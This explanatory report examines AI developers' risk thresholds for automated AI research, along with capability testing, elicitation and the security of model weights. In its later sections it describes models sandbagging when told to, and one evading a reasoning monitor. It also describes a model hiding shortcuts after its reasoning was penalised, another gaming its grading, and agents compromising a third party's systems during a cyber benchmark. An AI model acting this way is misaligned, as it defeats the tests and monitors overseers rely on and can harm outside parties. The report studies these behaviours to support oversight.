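AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. Doing this work well does not directly harm anyone, whereas coaching a novice through making a pathogen might. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI still have thresholds for automated AI research, because faster research would mean that models reach every other threshold sooner. Anthropic warns that automating AI research could by itself speed up progress so much that all the other threats in its table develop very quickly.

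If AI speeds up AI research, dangerous capabilities could arrive before safeguards are ready. Suppose a company expects its models to reach a dangerous level in biology in two years, and needs 18 months to build and test safeguards. At the normal pace, it has six months to spare. If the pace doubles, the dangerous model arrives after 12 months, six months before the safeguards are ready. If progress is five times as fast, the model arrives in less than five months.

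This assumes that work on safeguards doesn't speed up too. Some of it would, since models that write code faster can also find flaws in the company's own systems faster. But laboratory studies, new laws and vaccine stockpiles depend on people and physical equipment, and would probably fall behind. Fixed reporting schedules would fall behind too. Anthropic's Risk Reports can be six months apart, and at double speed that gap would cover what used to be a year of progress.

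OpenAI also worries that research could advance faster than its oversight practices, including those that keep people in control of the system. Google adds that a thief with enough computing power could use a stolen research model to build far more capable ones, so it recommends tighter security for these thresholds than for its others.

### What counts as a crossing

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have two tests for AI that speeds up AI research. Meeting either test crosses Anthropic's single threshold, while Google and OpenAI treat their two tests as separate levels.

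| Test | What has to be true | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Its research staff |
| Anthropic, doubling | Progress runs at twice the normal rate, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause | Both the rate it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest it has sustained without it |
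| Google, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress accelerate substantially | Historical rates |
| Google, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities | Roughly the team's full cost |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
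| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time, for several months | The pace of 2024 |

Testers can give a model research tasks to check whether it could replace researchers. The rate of progress is harder to attribute to one model, because it also depends on the company's staff, computers and other models. Google expects acceleration to come more from systems of models built into its workflows than from any single model. The same model could therefore reach the acceleration level at a company with plenty of computing power but not at one with less.

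Google uses its own rate of progress as evidence of whether a model speeds up AI research. This is sensible because Google does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so if its own staff can't speed up their work with a model, probably nobody else can. The same reasoning may not hold for weapons, where an attacker might work harder than Google's testers to draw out a model's capabilities.

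The tests also differ in how early they can give a warning. Google's acceleration level describes acceleration that has already happened. Anthropic's doubling test includes progress the company expects, so the company can act sooner, but its decision depends on a forecast. OpenAI put both a leading indicator (the superhuman scientist) and a lagging one (the faster model generations) into its Critical level.

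Google gives no figure for "substantially". OpenAI and Anthropic do, and OpenAI requires a much larger speedup for its Critical level than Anthropic does for its threshold. OpenAI's example is completing the step from its o1 model to its o3 model in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Research at OpenAI could run at four times the 2024 pace for a year without meeting this indicator for the Critical level.

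### From ninefold to 81-fold

By a doubled rate, Anthropic means as much progress in one year as two years would normally bring. Its example measures progress as growth in effective scale, essentially the same idea as the effective compute in its 2025 policy. If a company trains with three times as much compute each year and its methods become three times as efficient, effective scale grows ninefold:

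3 × 3 = 9

Two years of ninefold growth give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubled progress means 81-fold growth in a year. The company gets its usual ninefold growth in six months. On the same baseline, OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would mean 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold growth in a year.

Whether the rate of progress has doubled depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's 2025 policy used the average rate from 2018 to 2024, which the company estimated at 35-fold a year, so doubling it meant roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year.

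Doubling the researchers' output would achieve much less, because researchers improve methods but don't make chips arrive faster. If compute still grows threefold that year, methods must improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3) to reach the 81-fold total. At the normal rate of threefold a year, that improvement would take three years (3 × 3 × 3).

Researchers also need compute for their experiments, so improving methods three times as fast takes more than three times the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiment compute matter about equally. If compute for experiments stays the same, the speed of improvement then rises with the square root of labour. Applied to Anthropic's example, this gives:

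| Research labour | Speed of improvement in methods | Growth in effective scale in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Doubled | √2 ≈ 1.4 | 3 × 3^1.4 ≈ 14 |
| Ninefold | √9 = 3 | 3 × 3³ = 81 |

Doubling the labour makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. OpenAI's High level, with one assistant for each researcher, probably corresponds to a speedup of about this size. That fits OpenAI's description of the level as a sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate".

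Cotra's range for the labour needed is four to nine times the normal amount. She raises it to about ten because researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas faster, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. The two figures are close, but the first rests on a guess about how much experiments matter and the second on people's impressions of their own work. METR (2026) had warned in May that surveys of this kind seldom produce well-calibrated answers.

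Coding speed is an even rougher guide. If a researcher spends half the day writing code, a tool that did all of it instantly would at most double the researcher's output, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. In a discussion of Anthropic's coding figures that Thomas Kwa began on the forum LessWrong, one reader described seeing this on their own team, which could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

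### The revisions of April and July 2026

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating research. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and made two further changes after that.

The April revision changed how Anthropic decides in practice whether its models have crossed the threshold. The company called the revision mostly a clarification but acknowledged some substantive changes to bring the test closer to what it had intended.

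Anthropic revised the threshold again in July to cover a case in which the pace of overall progress stays constant or slows but is still much faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic decided that this case would not cross the threshold.

Suppose that chips become scarce and good ideas harder to find, so that people working without AI could manage only threefold growth a year instead of the baseline ninefold, but AI tools bring the total back to ninefold. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, since 3 × 3 = 9. However, the current wording also requires double the fastest progress that Anthropic has seen without significant AI help, over at least three model generations. That record is ninefold growth a year, so crossing the threshold would take 81-fold growth, far more than the ninefold growth in this example.

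Anthropic argues that a constant trend gives little reason to expect acceleration, because the slowdown elsewhere may keep cancelling out the gains from AI. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same thing faster. This seems right as far as warning time is concerned. If overall progress is constant, a model with dangerous biology capabilities will arrive no sooner than expected, so the company will have just as long to prepare.

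A critic could answer that the balance might not last. If the chip shortage ended, progress would jump without any model having become better at research, and Anthropic would need its extra protections at once. It could count the jump in advance only if it foresaw the end of the shortage. Someone who stole the model might also not face the same shortage.

The critic could also point out that AI would do a large share of the research in this case, however fast overall progress was. People would understand less of the work, and a misaligned model would have more chances to sabotage it. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned AI covers some of these risks, and the replacement test would eventually cover the rest. But a company that measured only the overall speed of its research could hand most of the work to AI without crossing a threshold.

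Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July wording was still in force on December 2, when Anthropic last updated its policy page.

### Anthropic's crossing

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through successive versions of the company's prospectus. On November 2, Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. The November 10 version removed the statement about current models.

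One day before that announcement, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company judged that the model had not met the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. The model also did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. The announcement and the system card are compatible because the doubling test covers expected progress across models. Nobody outside the company can check the forecast, because Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

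There is a good case for relying on a forecast, because a company that waited for proof would start its extra precautions late. Benchmark results come in only after the research behind them is finished, and Anthropic admitted in the November 2 filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

In February, Anthropic argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. In its May review, METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, in which it counted one missing answer as negative. It had also overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially well before automating all of it.

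By August the question was whether acceleration had reached a factor of two. Anthropic put it below that in the public version of its August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

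METR also measured how much Anthropic's AI progress has sped up. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

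That interval includes two, so the index alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's baseline is the average pace of an earlier period, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended pace that Anthropic achieved without much help from AI. If some stretch of that period was faster than its average, 1.9 overstates how close Anthropic is. Anthropic is fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the speed-up in late 2025. If that faster pace had lasted three model generations without much help from AI, it could have become the new baseline and raised the pace needed to cross the threshold.

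Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the public results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the estimate had risen from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then to 1.9 within a couple of months, as data on newer internal models came in. Someone looking only at released models could still see a single jump, at the first Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate.

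Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR took no payment and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, so those conclusions are more credible than a company's own word. But outsiders can't examine the reasons for the 80% estimate, the most important number for deciding whether automation caused the doubling.

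On November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that safety and security measures needed to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause only partly addresses the worry behind the threshold, because the acceleration comes from models Anthropic uses internally, and holding back a public release does not slow them down.

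### Google and OpenAI

Google reached a different conclusion about itself in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and said that people were still involved, although some parts of the work were becoming automated.

The first finding is directly relevant to Google's acceleration level, which depends on the overall rate of progress. But it does not resolve the case that concerned Anthropic in July, in which AI is already making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

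OpenAI classifies individual models and does not publish a rate of progress for the company as a whole. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it placed the model below High for self-improvement. That decision came before Astra and much of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's position now. For scale, Anthropic's twelvefold gain in researchers' productivity, if real, would be far above OpenAI's High level, while Anthropic's 1.9-fold rate of progress would be far below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level.

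### Why the figures don't line up

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The main published figures measure quite different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025, relative to earlier growth | METR, from Anthropic's data |
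| 26% | The share of Anthropic's research and development work that Claude led | Anthropic, using ratings from its own models |
| About 12 times | How much more productive Anthropic's staff feel with internal models | The staff themselves |
| No significant acceleration | Whether Google's AI research has sped up from end to end | Google |

No fixed rule converts a share of work into a speedup. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly while everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The effect could be larger, because people who still lead a project may use Claude for most of the steps. It could also be smaller, if experiments that are ready to run have to wait for computers. The rise from 1% to 26% in six months shows that the way Anthropic works is changing fast, but it is a poor basis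 for estimating the rate of progress.

The benchmark figure mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, doubts how well it applies to more complex work. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

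Google's result and METR's could both be correct, since they describe different companies. To find out whether Anthropic is getting further ahead of Google, someone would have to run the same tests on both companies' internal models over the same months. METR's access to Anthropic shows that an outside group can do this for at least one of the two companies.

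## Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold

The only direct test of whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon would be to let novices try, so companies collect indirect evidence. They start with cheap automated tests, move on to expensive trials run by experts, and then write down what they think the evidence shows.

Companies first screen a model, partly by its general benchmark scores. These scores are a reasonable guide because abilities tend to improve together, so a model that has become much better at ordinary programming has probably become better at finding security flaws too. If screening misses a dangerous model, the company may not test more closely until the next version.

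A company can run automated benchmarks on every version of a model because a program can mark the answers. However, OpenAI's indicative thresholds can be based on very few people's scores. One test requires models to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI calculated its 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, from only 12 scientists with PhDs, so the figure depends on the scores of two or three of them.

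### Alert levels

Google's alert thresholds give a useful warning only if they sit far enough below its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). How far depends on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since November 2023, performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. If a measure with no upper limit, such as the length of task a model can finish, doubles at that rate and a company runs a full assessment every six months, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(6/8), or about 1.7, between assessments. The alert then has to sit at about 60% of the critical level or lower to go off before the model crosses that level. If doubling takes four months, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, and the alert has to sit at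 about 35% or lower.

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports that the model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro. Like Gemini 3 Pro, it reached the alert threshold but did not give attackers enough uplift (extra ability compared with working without the model) to reach the CCL. Google kept its protections in that area in place. Once models have reached the alert threshold, it can't give further warning as they improve, so Google has to rely on the full assessment to tell whether they have reached the CCL.

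### Experts, outsiders and the verdict

An uplift trial can partly show whether a person could put a model's answers to use, which benchmarks can't. One group works on a task with the model, another works without it, and experts compare the results. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports an uplift trial on biological weapons, along with sessions in which specialists probed the models. In cybersecurity, experts can have a model attack real software in a sealed laboratory. If the model breaks in, the result is less open to dispute.

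*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks evaluators to add information that a score alone, such as 60% on a virology quiz, doesn't provide. They should identify the bottleneck that the model removes and say how speed, scale or required expertise changes. They should also say which human steps and physical constraints remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders.

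Outside testers bring their own tests and have no stake in the model's launch. OpenAI published outside testers' results for its Astra model from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the security company Irregular, and AISI.

No formula combines this evidence into a decision, so someone has to write an argument. Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon assesses the model for weapons risk against the CCL and then against the lower Tracked Capability Level. It then covers further fixed tests, outside testing, and whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed, before reaching a conclusion. In a good written argument, the writer also states where it is weak. Anthropic's *Pilot Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on the claim that a model was poor at deception on complex tasks, but added that the company was not highly confident in how well it had brought out those abilities.

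### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. They add tools and computing time to match what attackers and customers might have, because a simpler test can miss some of the model's abilities. A model that gets a hard question wrong when asked once without tools might get it right for an attacker who asks a hundred times, lets it run code and search the web, and puts several copies to work together. Ordinary customers could do the same six months after release, using software that did not exist when the company ran its tests.

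In trials on a browser and an operating system, OpenAI gave Astra web access, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (other agents that the model can direct). The hacking benchmark ExploitBench allows five attempts at each flaw and gives full marks if any one fully succeeds. A model with a 30% chance of full success on each attempt would get full marks on about 83% of the flaws, since 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. This measure is fair when an attacker can retry in private, but it overstates the model's ability when a first failure would alert the defender.

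Refusals can also hide a model's ability. Astra scored 63.3% on a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, well below the threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90%. The two scores imply about 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones, and 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers. SecureBio leaves refusals out, which would make the score 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both methods put the model above the threshold. For some tests, OpenAI and SecureBio avoid the problem by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse.

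But safe tests can't reproduce a classified network or a real crisis, and CSIS argues that after recent containment failures, testers shouldn't try to reproduce them perfectly. In one such failure, which OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, the company's agents compromised a third party's systems while being tested on ExploitGym, a cyberattack benchmark. For Astra, OpenAI used an updated version of the benchmark that runs entirely offline.

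Even a thorough test shows only the minimum a model can do, which is why OpenAI calls its results a "lower bound". Few novices can run 64 agents for a day, so heavy elicitation could exaggerate the danger, but the cost is falling. Irregular estimated that Astra cost about a third as much per solved challenge as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An amateur may fairly soon be able to afford work that only a well-funded tester can get out of a model this year.

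### When a company can't rule out a crossing

In May 2025, Anthropic applied a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called the step precautionary because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model could help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons, though it had not shown that the model could do so. OpenAI acted on the same reasoning in August 2026, after a few days of preliminary tests of Astra's cyber abilities.

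The rule moves the burden of proof. If a company must show a crossing before it acts, then uncertainty favours release. If it must rule one out, uncertainty favours restriction. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Restrictions are worth having when

p × cost of a missed crossing > (1 − p) × cost of needless restrictions

If a missed crossing would do 50 times as much harm as needless restrictions, the company should act whenever the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. The main argument for the rule is that a false alarm annoys customers and loses revenue but can be reversed, while a missed crossing could contribute to thousands of deaths.

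With stakes like these, a clean test result may not be enough. Suppose the company starts out thinking there is a 30% chance of a crossing, and its tests would catch a real one 80% of the time and never give a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, the chance of a crossing falls to

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

That figure is still above 2%, so the company should restrict the model. Tests that caught 98% of real crossings would bring the figure below 1%, and the company would not need to restrict the model. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to improve their tests. If they had to act only on proof of a crossing, a company that tested badly would face fewer restrictions.

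Restricting a model too early has drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending systems. It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A model that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who fix them, so a needless limit delays the fixes.

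The rule also obscures what a company found. "Treated as High" might describe a model that nearly everyone agrees is dangerous, or one that experts disagree about. If a company restricts model after model as a precaution, outsiders gradually become unable to learn anything from the label. Companies can fix this by reporting the finding separately from the decision, as OpenAI did when it at first reported only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

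Companies don't say how small the remaining doubt must be, which lets them apply the rule unevenly. In biology, OpenAI treats Astra as High as a precaution. But it says it need not treat Astra as Critical because the model scored below all four preliminary limits, even though those results are also lower bounds. Google uses "cannot rule out" wording in its lower-level threshold for stealth, but its spokespeople discuss the critical levels in terms of what the company finds. Helen King, a vice president at Google DeepMind, told Axios in July that the company would not launch a model if it found that the model reached a CCL without appropriate mitigations (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). She said this had not happened yet.

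The rule seems right for choosing safeguards, because one kind of mistake would do much more harm than the other. It would be easier to check if companies published even a rough estimate of p.

### Astra in biology

OpenAI used four tests for the High level, all of them about solving problems in the laboratory.

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's raw score | Counting refusals as correct |
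|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeds two thresholds on its raw scores and three once refusals are counted. The test it failed uses published procedures, which are the easiest material for a model because they are public. But human experts also did better on them, which raised the threshold. Astra's raw scores on published and unpublished procedures differ by only seven points, so it failed one test and passed the other mostly because the experts' scores differed.

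The tests for the Critical level require a model to predict the results of real experiments, most of them unpublished. Astra came closest to the limit when predicting how well altered versions of a virus used to carry gene therapies would assemble. It scored 0.528 against a limit of 0.600, while a freely available protein model scored 0.288. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529, so Astra showed no improvement on this test. On two other tests, the better of Astra's standard and helpful-only versions scored 0.40 against a limit of 0.60 and 0.45 against a limit of 0.75.

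SecureBio's results were also mixed. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. It scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens and six points lower on another. Its gains were clearer on longer tasks. When asked to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, the helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. A company that relied only on question-and-answer tests could have missed most of that improvement.

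### Astra in cybersecurity

The evidence here is stronger. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried, though some of that score probably came from memory. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different published flaw it recalled from its training.

The 20 flaws in OpenAI's replacement set became public only after Astra's training data ends, which addresses the concern that the model was recalling them from memory. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The results are weaker evidence of breadth, because all 20 flaws, like the 41 in the original set, are in one piece of software, V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser.

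To broaden its testing, OpenAI ran expert-led trials on widely used software with strong defences. The experts monitored safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the tested copy lacked some of the official release's protections and asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a trial on an operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and did not name the products.

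Irregular's findings are harder to reconcile with the Critical level. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's and Irregular's trials may have differed in targets, time or tools. OpenAI gave more weight to its own successes, which is reasonable because a working attack shows that the model has the ability, even if other attempts fail because testers didn't draw it out, as may have happened here.

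OpenAI rated Astra below High capability in self-improvement. The model solved 78% of 41 real bugs that had taken the company's researchers hours or days to fix, but this was still under the indicative threshold.

### Tests that wear out

A benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* looked at eight companies and found that the public benchmarks they reported most often had all saturated rapidly, including those meant to capture practical laboratory skill. Because such tests leave out much of what makes real laboratory work hard, Epoch AI was unsure what saturation implied about the danger. A very high score might mean that a novice could now succeed, or only that the test was too easy.

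Tests can also be faulty, as OpenAI found with two biology tests that it retired alongside Astra. In one, the model had to identify which proteins bind to a target without being told how many did, but some versions of the model worked out the number from the name of a setting on the test computer. Astra scored zero on this test, down from 7.6% for its predecessor, an odd result for a stronger model and another reason not to trust the test. The other test used an older AI system's predictions as the answer key, so a model could gain marks by repeating that system's mistakes.

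OpenAI has responded by replacing old tests with ones built on private or very recent data. This helps with contamination, but results on the new tests can't be compared with earlier models' results on the old ones. Outsiders also can't see private questions, which makes the results harder for them to check. Epoch AI found that most tests other than the public benchmarks were often very opaque, perhaps to avoid giving attackers useful information. Companies can still describe their methods without publishing the questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting standard called STREAM, so readers can see what each developer includes or omits.

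### Models that recognise tests or hold back

A model would undermine all of these tests if it deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging, or behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested. Testers often look for signs of such behaviour in the model's written reasoning, which may include a statement that it seems to be in a test.

If models remark less often that they are being tested, they do not necessarily recognize tests less often. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests, predicts that these remarks will peak when models are capable enough to recognize a test but not yet capable enough to avoid saying so. After that, models would make fewer such remarks even as they recognized tests more often.

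To test how well Astra could deliberately underperform, OpenAI told it to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A drop of that size would lower its raw score on the unpublished laboratory procedures from 48% to about 32%, below the threshold for High. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, an AI monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret.

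AISI's results help to explain why. When told to follow a constraint on how it wrote its reasoning, Astra complied in 93% of samples, up from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also needs to write down less of its reasoning. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems at a "time horizon" of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for Sol, though AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. AISI did not test whether Astra escapes monitoring.

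OpenAI points out that it instructed Astra to behave this way, and that in other tests the model broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. It also found no sign of hidden messages in the model's reasoning, and a monitor that could see both reasoning and actions caught every attack in one trial. These results are somewhat reassuring, but good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use if the model recognises the tests. OpenAI revised its system card a week after the launch to stress this limitation, and says it needs ways to audit a model that don't depend on reading its reasoning.

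Training can accidentally make a model less likely to mention its shortcuts in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google mistakenly penalised a model for discussing shortcuts there. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved. In response, Google avoids penalising models for what they write in their reasoning. Argon itself did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

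Testers can also check for deliberate underperformance without examining the model's reasoning. Since related abilities rise together, they can compare a model's results on dangerous tasks with its results on harmless ones that need the same skills. A model that is excellent at ordinary virology but unexpectedly poor at hazardous virology warrants further investigation. To evade this check, the model would have to underperform across the whole field, which would make it less useful and the underperformance easier to notice.

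### Little time for outside testers

On August 7, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra. It released the model less than four weeks later, on September 3. AISI completed four tests, all without the tools and long tasks that Astra would be given in actual use. It could not finish testing Astra as an agent, which would have shown more directly whether the model can get past a monitor, and it said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Summaries of the model's reasoning were also missing from up to 80% of Astra's long simulated cyber runs, which could undermine AISI's planned monitoring method.

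Outside testers can discover a danger during a short visit, but finding nothing in two days does little to rule one out. Late access is therefore a particular problem under a rule that requires companies to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Companies can agree to allow more time, as Anthropic did when it gave METR 11 weeks.

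## Controls during training and inside the company

Companies often run a model for weeks or months before outside testers see it. In that time, a thief could copy the weights and run the model without the safeguards planned for customers. An employee could misuse the model, perhaps through internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. The model could also do damage by itself while the company trains or tests it, as several of OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

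Testing for dangerous abilities makes that last problem worse. To find out everything a model can do, testers turn off its refusals and give it hacking tools, so the company's strongest model has the fewest safeguards during these tests.

### Five classes of attacker

Google and Anthropic both use a scale from RAND, an American research institute, to describe the protection of model weights. In a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND divided attackers into five classes by skill, time and money, and defined a security level to match each. A company at level 3, for example, can probably stop attackers of the third class and anyone weaker.

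| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
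| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

Insiders are in the third class because an employee starts with access that an outside hacker might need months to get. Attackers' budgets grow only tenfold from level 3 to level 4, but state agencies also have legal protection at home and can intercept communications. RAND did not think any company could reach level 5 in 2024, and expected that doing so would require help from national security agencies.

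RAND also listed concrete measures for each level, but offered them as information, not as a standard. Google follows RAND's goals without specifying the measures. Two companies could therefore both claim level 3 but protect their weights in different ways.

### Which level for which model

| Security level | Models it applies to | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Google, level 2+ | Those at a critical level for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | RAND's second class, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government |
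| Google, level 3 | Those that have substantially accelerated AI progress | RAND's third class |
| Google, level 4 | Those that can do all the work of an AI research team | RAND's fourth class |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Those that might help make chemical or biological weapons | Attackers outside government, except sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic's advice to the industry | Those that can replace a leading weapons specialist, or that meet its threshold for automated research | Roughly RAND's fourth class |

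Google added level 2+ to RAND's scale. On top of RAND's level 2, it might include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, a search of the training data for signs of tampering, and round-the-clock incident response. Level 3 adds measures that stop anyone from accessing the weights alone. Level 4 may also include isolating the weights and strengthening security at the data centre.

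Google thinks level 2+ is enough for a weapons model because the groups that would gain most from one have few resources and probably couldn't carry out a theft on the scale of RAND's third class. That may be true, but a more capable thief could sell the weights or post them online, and then amateurs would have them too. Google itself warns that a leak could be highly damaging because some of these weapons are hard to defend against.

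Google accepts that a well-resourced state might want a cyber model's weights, and level 2+ security is not designed to stop such a state from stealing them. It argues that defenders could respond with automated defences, and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. That response works only if defenders have a comparable model and enough time to fix their software before the thief attacks it.

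These levels are recommendations. Google can accept weaker security if it judges the existing protections adequate, for instance because they match those other companies use for similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

### The insiders that ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers both misuse by customers and theft of the weights. Its protections against theft are meant to stop attackers who do not work for a state. Anthropic's 2025 policy reserved protection against states for a stricter standard, ASL-4.

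Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, or insiders whom a state has recruited or coerced. Before May 2025, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders whom a state had recruited or coerced. Anthropic widened the exclusion, which made the standard easier to meet, in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model.

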